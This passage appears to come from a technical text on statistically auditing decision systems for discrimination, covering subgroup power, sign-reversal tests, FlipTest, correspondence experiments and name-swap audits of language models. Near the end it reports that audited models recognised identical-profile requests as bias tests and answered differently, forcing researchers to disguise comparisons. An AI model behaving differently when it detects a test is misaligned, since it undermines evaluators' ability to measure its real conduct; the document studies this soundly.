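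Small groups require even larger samples. If a group contains a share *q* of the applicants, the standard error of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is 1/√(*q*(1 − *q*)) times that of the overall effect. For a group with a tenth of the applicants, the standard error is 3.3 times as large, and detecting a difference half the size of the overall effect takes 44 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect.

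### A tenth of the Boston applicants

The Boston mortgage data cover 2,380 people. A tenth of them with the average racial mix would contain about 34 Black and 204 white applicants. At the overall refusal rates of 28% and 9%, the standard error of the gap in that tenth would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{34}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{204}}\approx 0.08$$

With a standard error of 8 points, 80% power requires a gap of about 22 points. The model Chernozhukov and colleagues fitted to these data gave effects between 0 and 15 points. A test within one tenth would detect a 15-point effect slightly less than half the time, and the average effect of about 5 points only 10% of the time. If the auditor tested all ten tenths with a Bonferroni correction, 80% power would require a gap of about 29 points.

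Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 Black applicants. Having ten times as many white applicants would lower the standard error only from 8.0 to 7.7 points.

The model's effects differ between groups because of its logistic curve, so an auditor who wants to check whether race really matters more in one group has to rely on data from the people in that group. The model's most affected tenth included about 88 Black people, and its least affected tenth included only about 17. The standard error of the difference between the two tenths' effects is about 10 points. The model implies a difference of 9 to 15 points, which a direct comparison would detect 15% to 30% of the time.

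Modern mortgage datasets are much larger. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) uses 2022 data from New York State on 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants, with refusal rates of 9.5% and 17.0%. An audit would have 80% power to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points in a subgroup containing a tenth of these applicants, or about 13 points in one containing a hundredth. Both figures are for raw gaps, and adjusting for confounders would increase them if overlap were poor.

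### Claims in order of difficulty

The number of records an audit needs also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Claims lower in this table are generally harder to support.

| Claim | What the auditor has to show |
|---|---|
| The effect varies | Some people have a different average effect from others |
| One broad group is affected more | The effect in this group is larger than in the rest of the population |
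| The effect changes direction | The attribute harms one group and benefits another |
| The boundary is right | This rule describes the affected people better than similar rules do |
| A named person was harmed | This person's outcome would have been better under another value of the attribute |

The order is not strict, since a large sign reversal is easier to detect than a small difference in size.

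To test the first claim, an auditor can use an omnibus test, which checks for any variation in the effect. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) presents one that separates the characteristics used for adjustment from those used to look for variation. With this test, an auditor could adjust for everything in a loan file but check only whether the effect varies with region and occupation.

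An omnibus test looks for differences across all groups at once, which makes it less likely to detect a difference confined to one group than a direct test of that group. Suppose applicants are divided into ten equal groups, and the effect in one group is three standard errors away from the effect in the rest. A direct comparison of that group with the rest would detect the difference 85% of the time, but an omnibus test across all ten groups would detect it only 51% of the time. An auditor who already suspects a particular group should therefore test that group directly.

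Auditors also need to distinguish a group that is affected more than another from one that is the only group affected. A significant effect in just one group does not show that the other is unaffected, although this is a common argument. If the true effect were two standard errors from zero in both groups, then half the time it would be significant in exactly one of them. Hudson and Shojaie (2020) show in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* that the standard likelihood ratio test can never establish that only one group is affected, because no estimate can prove that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing whether one effect is at least, say, three times as large as the other.

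Ordinary records, however many there are, can only bound the number of people who were harmed, so they cannot establish the last claim in the table.

### Testing for a sign reversal

Statisticians call a sign reversal a "qualitative interaction". Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the most widely used test for it in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that the effect never points in opposite directions, although it may be zero in some groups. For two groups with estimated effects τ̂<sub>1</sub> and τ̂<sub>2</sub> and standard errors *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the test statistic is zero if the estimates have the same sign. Otherwise it is:

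$$T=\min\left(\frac{\hat\tau_1^2}{s_1^2},\;\frac{\hat\tau_2^2}{s_2^2}\right), \qquad p=\tfrac12\,P(\chi^2_1>T)$$

Here χ²<sub>1</sub> is the square of a standard normal variable. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, both estimates have to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. The auditor does not have to correct for making two comparisons, because both estimates have to pass this threshold. The false alarm rate is 5% if one true effect is zero and the other is very large, and 0.5% if both are zero.

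This is a harder test to pass than a test for a difference. For the hiring pool, with effects of −10 and +10 points, the chances of success are:

| Applicants in the test data | Detecting a difference | Detecting a sign reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 88% |

These figures assume that the auditor has already identified the career gap as the dividing line, for example in another part of the data.

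*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) reanalysed a trial of 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling the body during surgery for a brain aneurysm improved recovery. With cooling, the share of patients with a good outcome rose from 57% to 69% among men and fell from 66% to 64% among women. The difference in effect between the sexes was significant (*p* = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test for effects in opposite directions gave a *p*-value above 0.2, because the estimated effect for women was only about 0.4 standard errors below zero. The data suggest that cooling helped men more than women, but they do not establish that it harmed women.

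Bayman and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to calculate the probability of a sign reversal, which was 16% before they included the data and 64% after. But the probability of a benefit of at least 10 points for one sex and a harm of at least 10 points for the other was practically zero. An auditor who reports a sign reversal should therefore give the size of both effects, since the benefit to one group may be too small to matter in practice.

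With more than two groups, the auditor divides each estimate by its standard error, squares the result, adds up the squares separately for positive and negative estimates, and uses the smaller total. That total has to exceed about 2.7 with two groups and 11 with ten. If nine estimates were positive and one was 2.5 standard errors below zero, the smaller total would be 6.25, which is below the threshold for ten groups. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes how to apply the test to differences in rates, such as gaps in refusals. An alternative test by Steven Piantadosi and Gail uses only the highest and lowest estimates, and they recommend it when few groups go against the general direction.

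The threshold has to rise because some estimates will often be negative even when no true effect is. Suppose being Black raised the refusal rate by 5.3 percentage points in each of ten equal groups of the Boston applicants, and each group's estimate had a standard error of 8 points. Each estimate would have a 25% chance of being negative, and the chance that at least one of the ten was negative would be about 95%. Sorting people by their estimated effects makes this problem worse.

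A model's form can also make a sign reversal impossible to detect. The Boston model has only one coefficient for race, so all its estimated effects have the same sign. The absence of negative estimates is therefore not evidence that race affected everyone in the same direction.

Even well-known examples can be inconclusive. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that Gail and Simon's test gave a *p*-value of 0.0877 for the trial data they used to illustrate it.

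Their test also assumes that the estimates are independent, which is false when groups overlap. For example, a 25-year-old Black applicant counts among both Black applicants and applicants under 30. *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) develops two tests for any fixed number of correlated estimates. The first protects against the worst case that the null hypothesis allows. The second does the same after using the data to rule out some of the cases the null hypothesis allows, which can increase power when several groups have strong effects in the same direction. With only two independent groups, the first test is more powerful.

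Kim also describes how such tests could help researchers study why employers discriminate. In a model by Bharadwaj and colleagues, two groups are equally productive on average. If one group's wage distribution is lower throughout, the model implies that some employers dislike the group. If the distributions cross, employers may instead be using group membership to guess productivity they can't observe, or may not be discriminating at all. To show that the distributions cross, a researcher has to show that the gap between them changes sign across wage levels.

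### Finding the right boundary

The exact boundary of an affected group is hard to establish because only people near it provide evidence of where it lies. Suppose an audit reports an effect on applicants aged 45 and over, when the effect really begins at 50. Only data on applicants aged 45 to 49 can reveal the error. If they are 5% of 2,000 applicants, the standard error of the effect among them is about 10 points. Detecting a 10-point effect among them with 80% power would take about 780 people aged 45 to 49, so the audit would need nearly 16,000 applicants in total.

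If an effect is very small, more data may not help an audit define the affected group fully. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulated breast cancer trials in which the affected group was premenopausal women with low oestrogen-receptor levels. The search was more likely to find the receptor condition in larger samples. When the effect was clear, larger samples also made it more likely to choose menopause over age as the second condition. When there was almost no effect, the split between menopause and age stayed about the same at every sample size. An auditor could then identify the broad group but not its second condition.

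Search methods can also fail when the evidence is strong. Yang and colleagues simulated a treatment that raised the success rate from 20% to 80% in about a sixth of the population and lowered it from 75% to 20% in another sixth. Even with 1,000 people, the smallest sample they used, the 60-point effect is about nine standard errors from zero. Several methods designed to find such groups still recovered them poorly or chose groups with smaller effects. A power calculation for a known group therefore gives an upper limit on what a search is likely to achieve.

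How methods rank in a simulation depends partly on the groups researchers build into it. In *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025), tree-based methods recovered the groups much better than Bayesian linear regression did. The paper calls this unsurprising, because the simulated population was divided into distinct groups. A simulation in which the effect changed gradually with age would have no true boundary to recover.

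A good benchmark should also include a population in which no group is affected differently from the rest. In one of the six scenarios in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026), the effect is the same for everyone, but outcomes depend on people's characteristics in complicated ways. This tests whether a method wrongly reports people with bad outcomes as strongly affected. An auditor choosing a method should check its results in such a scenario first, since a method that always reports a group can look good whenever one exists.

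### How well group differences hold up

Large datasets can support detailed claims. In *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity*, Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler (2018) used a 2016 survey of 642,229 full-time workers, about 20 times as many as the earlier wage study by Chernozhukov and colleagues. They estimated how the wage gap varies with marital status, children, race, occupation, industry and other characteristics, and calculated confidence bands that cover all the estimated gaps at once.

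| Women's education | Median estimated gap | Earn significantly less than comparable men | Earn significantly more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | at least 21% | 90% | none reported |
| Bachelor's degree or more | about 9% (not significant) | 40% | 4% |

The 4% is much better evidence of a sign reversal than a few negative estimates, because the bands account for the number of comparisons. Bach and colleagues also found that the gap was 9 to 12 points larger for married women living with their husbands than for women who had never married. This agrees with the earlier study, which used a different survey. But the two studies share an author and a similar approach, and career breaks, which neither survey records, could produce the same pattern in both.

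Smaller samples give much less certainty. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) analyses a smaller set of US wage data from 2015. The estimates suggest that the wage gap between men and women varies with education, but the simultaneous confidence intervals for every interaction with sex include zero.

Clinical trials have a poor record of identifying groups that a treatment affects differently, even though they randomize the treatment. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined 379 cancer trials with 331,653 participants and rated most claims that a treatment worked differently in some patients as having low or very low credibility. Trials usually enrol only enough patients to detect the overall effect, so they have little power to compare groups.

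Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, checked 117 claims about subgroups in the abstracts of randomized trials. A significant test of the difference between groups supported only 46 of the claims, and most of these fell short on other safeguards, such as choosing the groups in advance or correcting for multiple tests. Later studies tried to corroborate only five of the 46, and Wallach and colleagues report that none found a significant difference.

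All five original findings could be true even though all five follow-ups failed. If each finding had one follow-up with 10% power, all five would fail 59% of the time. With 80% power, all five would fail about once in 3,000 times. A follow-up audit therefore needs its own power calculation, based on a smaller difference than the first audit reported, because the first estimate is probably exaggerated.

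## Audits in which the attribute can be switched

An auditor with query access can submit chosen inputs to a model and see the outputs. This often lets the auditor observe one person's outcome under both values of the sensitive attribute, which ordinary records never show. If the model takes sex as an input and always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the recorded sex. Any difference between the outputs is the direct effect of recorded sex on the model's decision about that person.

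### What the auditor learns from a switch

In the hiring example, the approval rates showed only that between 10% and 50% of the applicants with a career gap would lose approval if recorded as women. If a model had made the decisions, the auditor could submit all 1,000 applications twice, once as men and once as women, and count the decisions that change. Suppose 150 people lose approval as women and 50 gain it. The auditor knows who these 200 people are and can look for what distinguishes the 150 from the 50.

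Switching an applicant's sex requires no assumptions about confounders, because nothing else in the application changes. Overlap is also no longer a problem, since every applicant appears under both sexes. A rule that describes the 150 could still fit them by chance, but the auditor can test it on newly written applications instead of setting aside half the records.

Switching also makes averages more precise. If the model approves *b* of *n* profiles only as men and *c* only as women, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately:

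$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Profiles that get the same decision before and after the switch add no noise. If 150 of 1,000 profiles change in one direction and 50 in the other, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. Comparing 1,000 women with 1,000 different men would give 2.2 points. The advantage grows when few decisions change. If 6% change, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,200 pairs. An unpaired comparison with approval rates near 50% would take about 9,800 women and 9,800 men. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that common fairness toolkits, such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, do not support paired data, so auditors who rely on them lose this precision.

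### What stays uncertain

Switching the attribute can miss discrimination through proxies. Suppose a lender's model ignores race but deducts points for postcodes where mostly Black people live. Changing an applicant's recorded race would not change their score. The auditor could change the postcode too, but would have to decide where each applicant would have lived had their race been different, which requires the causal assumptions that the switch avoided.

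The share of decisions that change also depends on which profiles the auditor submits. For the earlier lender that deducts 20 points from Black applicants, the switch changes the decision only for people who would score from 600 to 619 as white applicants. If 3% of real applicants are in that range but half the test profiles are, the auditor will find changes in half the tests. Each test result is correct, but the share of changed decisions is much higher than it would be among real applicants.

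Some altered profiles are unrealistic. An application that mentions maternity leave or a women's college looks odd with a man's name on it, and a model's response to it may not resemble its response to any real applicant.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model approves a borderline application half the time under either name. If the auditor submits it once under each, the applicant will seem harmed in a quarter of such tests and helped in another quarter. Even with 100 submissions under each name, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Auditors often set the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this does not guarantee identical answers.

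### Pairing people with FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, designed a method that also works for models that don't receive the attribute. Instead of changing a woman's recorded sex, the auditor pairs her with a male counterpart and submits both to the model. The pairs come from optimal transport, a way of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. With *n* women and *n* men, it gives each woman *x<sub>i</sub>* a different man *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) so as to minimize:

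$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c(x_i, f(x_i))$$

The cost *c* measures how different the two people are. Black and colleagues calculate it by adding up the differences between the two people's characteristics and squaring the total. Because the method has to use every man once, it does not always pair a woman with the man most like her. If men generally have more work experience, it will pair many women with men who have more experience than they do.

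The women whose counterparts get a different decision form two "flipsets". The model rejects the women in the negative flipset but accepts their counterparts, and it does the opposite for the positive flipset. An auditor can compare a flipset with all women to see how its members differ from women overall, then compare those members with their counterparts to see which characteristics may have caused the different decisions.

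With exact pairs, the gap in approval rates equals the difference in size between the two flipsets divided by the number of women. If both flipsets are large and the same size, women and men are therefore approved at equal rates, but particular groups may still be treated unequally.

Black and colleagues tried this on simulated hiring data with 10,000 women and 10,000 men. The model received only work experience and hair length, so there was no sex input to switch. Its developers had trained it to hire women and men at similar rates, and it hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. FlipTest put 1,215 women in the positive flipset and 715 in the negative one. The women in the negative flipset had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, but less experience than their male counterparts. The model was using long hair as a sign of being a woman, which hurt short-haired women.

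The flipsets, at 12% and 7%, imply a hiring gap of 5 points, although the actual gap was about 3. The two figures can differ because the pairs were approximate. Exact pairing is slow for large datasets, and a person's counterpart can change greatly depending on who else is in the sample. Black and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to generate an artificial counterpart for each person. When they paired two groups with identical distributions, about 3% of people ended up in each flipset by mistake. Both hiring flipsets are clearly larger than that.

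Pairing whole populations can also produce misleading matches. Using Chicago police data, Black and colleagues deliberately made a risk model rely on drug arrests, and FlipTest correctly identified that feature. But among people labelled high-risk in the data, the model predicted low risk for 102 Black people and high risk for their white counterparts. Nearly all the white people labelled high-risk were young, so FlipTest had paired older Black people with younger white people, and the model gave great weight to age.

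FlipTest measures the whole gap between two groups, including any part that the attribute did not cause. In one simulation, the only characteristic was the number of past arrests, which was higher in one group. When FairTest compared people with similar characteristics, the disparity shrank within smaller groups. When FlipTest paired people with different numbers of arrests, 2,572 decisions changed in one direction and none in the other. The more useful comparison depends on whether arrests are a legitimate basis for the decision. Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

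### A different meaning of "counterfactual"

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, by Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, presents FACTS, a method for checking whether rejected people in one group have to change more than those in another to get a model's approval. A counterfactual in FACTS is a version of a rejected person's profile that the model would approve. It changes features such as income or education but keeps the person's race or sex the same.

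Which group finds approval harder to reach depends on how the auditor measures difficulty. In one example, an employer's model has refused promotion to five employees of each of two races. The average effort needed to reach approval is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second average is higher only because one employee needs an effort of 6. If nobody can realistically manage an effort above 2, 80% of the second group can still reach approval, compared with 60% of the first.

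FACTS also tests the same change on everyone in a group, as if an employer had introduced a training programme. It searches for groups defined by rules, such as people with more than nine years of education, so the auditor does not have to choose them beforehand. It then ranks the groups by how unequal these opportunities are for the two races or sexes.

A switch test and FACTS can give different results for the same model, and both can be correct. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves applicants who score 600 or more. The women it refuses average 550, and the men it refuses average 580. Switching sex would change no decisions, but the refused women would need larger improvements on average to be approved. FACTS would report this difference, which does not measure how the lender would have treated a woman had she been a man.

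### Jobs and firms that discriminate

Researchers audit human employers with correspondence experiments, which send fictitious applications to real jobs and randomly assign the names. Each job receives only a few applications, so its responses alone are weak evidence. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, treat each job as a small experiment and use the results from all the jobs to interpret each job's responses.

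Suppose 100 employers each receive two applications with white names and two with Black names, and each calls back two applicants. An employer that ignores names is equally likely to choose any of the six possible pairs, so it calls both white applicants one time in six, both Black applicants one time in six, and one of each the rest of the time. Now suppose 45 employers call both white applicants, 50 call one of each and 5 call both Black applicants. At most about 30 of the employers can be ignoring names, because 30 such employers would, on average, include five that call both Black applicants, and there are only five. Those 30 would also include about five of the 45 that call both white applicants, so at least about 40 of the 45, or 89%, discriminate.

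Kline and Walters used a more general version of this reasoning on three experiments:

| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Average callback gap | Estimated minimum share of jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, race | 1,112 | 4 | 3.1 points against Black names | 13% against Black applicants |
| US college graduates, race | 2,305 | 4 | 2.6 points against Black names | 17% against Black applicants |
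| Mexico City, sex | 802 | 8 | 3.0 points against men | 19% against men, 9% against women |

Discrimination was slight in most jobs and heavy in a few. In Boston and Chicago, the gap had a standard deviation of about 8 points across jobs. In Mexico City, sex had opposite effects in different jobs, which can't be seen from the average gap.

In the experiment with college graduates, Kline and Walters estimated that employers discriminated in at least 85% of the jobs for which they called both white applicants and neither Black applicant. An investigator who flagged all of these jobs would therefore have a false discovery rate of at most 15%. The method assumes that an employer's response to one application does not depend on the others it receives. Kline and Walters tested this assumption in two of the experiments and found no clear violation.

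A regulator would still miss most jobs where employers discriminate. Kline and Walters estimate that, with ten applications per job, a regulator could detect 7% to 10% of these jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. If employers discriminate in 170 of 1,000 jobs, the regulator would correctly flag 12 to 17, wrongly flag fewer than two and miss more than 150.

Some of these minimum shares are very uncertain. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, reanalysed the Mexico City data to allow for sampling error. Kline and Walters had estimated that at least 74% of jobs that called one woman and no men discriminated against men, but the lower 95% confidence bound was only 2%. For jobs that called four women and no men, the estimate was 97% and the bound was 88%. Only the second finding is strong enough to justify an investigation.

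Sending many applications to the same firm gives better evidence about that firm. In the experiment with 108 large employers described earlier, Kline and colleagues found that Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They classified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants while holding the false discovery rate to 5%, so about one of the 23 would be a false alarm.

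In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) then named 97 of the firms and graded them. Their method ranks one firm below another only if the probability that it discriminates more is high enough, at least 80% for a single pair. The method produced three grades for race, with an expected 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. The average gap in contact rates was 24% in the two firms with the worst grade and 3% in those with the best.

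Industry explains about half of the variation between firms. Including it in the grading raised the number of firms with the worst grade from two to nine and the expected share of misordered pairs to 5.6%. It also makes a firm's grade depend partly on how other firms in its industry behave. Such a grade may help a regulator decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence against the firm itself.

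The report card's grades for sex indicated a strong preference for male names at four firms and for female names at four others. The rest had negligible average gaps. The earlier analysis could identify only one firm that discriminated by sex, but the two results are consistent because the grades limit mistakes in ranking rather than false accusations.

### Differences between occupations

A firm's average can also hide differences between its jobs. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs but 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. In management, callbacks were 18% to 28% lower for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men than for white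 men.

Braun and colleagues grouped the jobs by occupation and by the tasks they involve, without using the estimated effects. Gaps were largest in jobs that require analytical and interpersonal skills and little routine work. They attribute this to employers relying more on subjective judgment when hiring for these jobs. But employers and tasks were not randomly matched, so other features of the jobs could be responsible.

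The researchers also assigned qualifications at random, which gives stronger evidence. In jobs with little room for judgment, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7. The original gap was only about 2 points, so these qualifications may have closed it completely, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller reduction. In jobs with more room for judgment, the same qualifications did not narrow the gap. A qualification can therefore change the effect of race or sex in one kind of job but not in another, and an audit that looked only at qualifications could miss this.

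### Testing fairness interventions with audit data

Employers may train a hiring model on past decisions and try to remove discrimination by balancing the data. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with data from an age-discrimination experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, although their résumés were otherwise comparable.

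The researchers trained classifiers to imitate these decisions. For one version, they equalized the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who had received no callback. They then measured the gap in false positive rates, which is how much more often a classifier selected younger applicants than older ones among those who had received no callback.

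The employers' decisions were biased in the test data as well as the training data. To correct the decisions, Sariola and colleagues used the Virtual Twins method described earlier to estimate how much age had affected each applicant. They removed callbacks from younger applicants and added them for older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. A positive number in the table means the random forest favoured younger applicants.

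| Training data | Test data | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equal callback rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates | Corrected | 4.2 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | 1.7 points |

Balancing seemed to have reversed the discrimination when tested on the original data, but it still favoured younger applicants when tested on the corrected data. The corresponding gap for a neural network was 9.5 points. Training on corrected decisions reduced the random forest's gap by 60% and slightly lowered its accuracy.

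These results depend on having corrected the right decisions, and nobody knows which applicants would have received callbacks without age discrimination. The published procedure also appears to select the wrong applicants. It adds callbacks for the older applicants with the smallest estimated benefit from being younger, but the benefit should be largest for those whom employers rejected because of their age. Unless this is a misprint, the added callbacks went to the wrong people.

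Two simpler checks would not require knowing who deserved a callback. The researchers could have compared how often a classifier selects younger and older applicants. Age was assigned at random in the experiment, so any systematic difference would be an effect of age. The researchers could also have switched each applicant's age and counted the decisions that changed.

Sariola and colleagues then made the data less like an experiment by removing applicants until 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued. A neural network trained on balanced callbacks had a gap of −11 points with the original decisions and +27 points with corrected ones. Sariola (2025) adds in a separate summary of this research, *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, that balancing could create discrimination when one group really was better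 qualified. Equal callback rates are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect of age among people with similar qualifications.

### Language models and swapped names

A language model is usually given a name rather than a field for race or sex, so auditors swap names, as in the experiments on employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models from eight companies. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether to offer an interview.

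GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave positive answers for white names 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap as among the large employers. Later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused the reversal. Their explanation is plausible, but one older model is weak evidence for a trend across generations.

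The number of changed decisions in each direction is more informative than the average gap. The counts for the last two models below can be calculated from their gaps and total changed decisions.

| Model | Average gap | Yes only with the white name | Yes only with the Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for white names | 953 | 443 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | about 193 | about 354 |
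| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 points for Black names | about 1,460 | about 2,183 |

Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names on average, but it rejected applicants under a Black name and accepted them under a white name more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Race may have had opposite effects in different jobs. The model may also have reacted to particular names, since each switch changed the whole name. Swapping one white name for another would show how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to race.

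Vohra and Ravikiran included this kind of control in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. They chose 36 comparisons before collecting the data, and none was significant after they controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. The models approved 56% of lending applications, with no detectable differences between groups.

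The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference. Rewording the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but their names happened to be on weaker applications in that part of the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

The models could also recognise the test. When four candidates had identical applications except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time, and their responses usually described the request as a fairness or bias test. The same happened when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The researchers therefore hid the comparison by mixing applications of different quality. For hiring, this audit was precise enough to rule out a ranking disadvantage for Black names as large as the largest racial penalty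 in an earlier study of charitable aid. It was not precise enough to do so for lending or triage.

Other audits found that the measured effects can depend on the model, the context and the way a group is signalled. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos with 30,384 evaluations of paired résumés, in which the effects of race and gender were close to zero overall but small effects appeared for some combinations of model and context. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare ways of signalling the same group, and found that both the size and the direction of the measured bias could change with the signal. An auditor who tests only names may therefore miss how a model responds when an applicant states their race or writes in a particular dialect.

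Effects can also appear in the text that a model writes before anyone makes a decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. The facts in the summaries stayed mostly the same when the names changed, but the evaluative language varied, especially in the most extreme cases. In simulated hiring decisions based on the summaries, this variation made outcomes less stable in both directions without consistently favouring one group, so comparing average rates could miss the effect.

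A model can appear fair because it judges applications badly, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". If a model ignores most of a résumé, changing the name may have no effect, but removing the applicant's qualifications may have no effect either. An auditor can check for this by also submitting clearly stronger and weaker versions of the same application.

The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran both used racial and gender groups chosen beforehand, and neither used the changed decisions to form new ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 base profiles in each domain would be too few to learn which kinds of applicant the models treat differently. Gao and colleagues' audit has 6,000 postings, so an auditor could search half of them for the kinds of job in which switching between a white and a Black name most often changes the answer, keeping all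 four pairs for a posting in the same half. The auditor could then test those findings on the other half with new names, and on further postings if the results were too imprecise.

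## How choosing groups after seeing the data can mislead an audit

An auditor who tests groups correctly can still mislead people by choosing which results to show. Searching data for affected groups is honest exploration if the auditor reports what the search covered and treats the findings as leads. It becomes misleading when someone picks a group, metric or cut-off because of the result it gives, then presents it as the only one they tried. An accuser can search until some group looks harmed, and an audited company can search for a comparison that shows no harm.

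### Fairness hacking

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named this practice after "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Fairness hackers may want to find a disparity or to find none, and a company usually hopes to find none. Meding and Hagendorff distinguish between choosing which attributes to report under one fairness metric and choosing the metric itself.

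One simulation used 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and a model that was right 75% of the time regardless of a person's attributes. Some attributes showed a gap in error rates by chance. When each attribute splits the people into two groups of about 50, the largest of the 1,000 gaps would typically exceed 25 percentage points. An accuser could report the attribute with that gap, while the company could point to one with no gap.

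Meding and Hagendorff then trained a model on a US medical survey to predict who uses a lot of care, and compared its results across 134 attributes. The table shows the gaps between Black and white people in percentage points.

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval for race alone | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to use a lot of care | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |
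| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Share of actual heavy users identified | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |

Only the first gap is still significant after the Bonferroni correction, although the article's text says the gap in error rates is too. Meding and Hagendorff recommend correcting for the number of attributes, but a company could use the correction to hide a disparity. Adding enough attributes like being widowed, which was one of the 134, could widen the interval for race until it included zero. The gap in error rates would still be significant after a correction for about 70 attributes, but not for 134. An auditor can prevent this by naming race as the main comparison beforehand, which removes the need to correct for the others. Meding and Hagendorff also advise choosing the sensitive attributes in advance, on ethical and legal grounds.

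Changing the metric can reverse the apparent direction of bias. In the same survey, eight of twelve metrics indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. Meding and Hagendorff compare this to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking, but a company could exploit the same conflict by reporting only the metric that suits it.

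### One model, 28 scores

A company may not even need to change the metric. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They scored each version in 28 ways by varying three choices:

- whether to compare white people with everyone else, or to take the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups
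- whether to leave certain racial groups out of the evaluation
- whether to use all the test data or only part of it, such as the records from San Francisco

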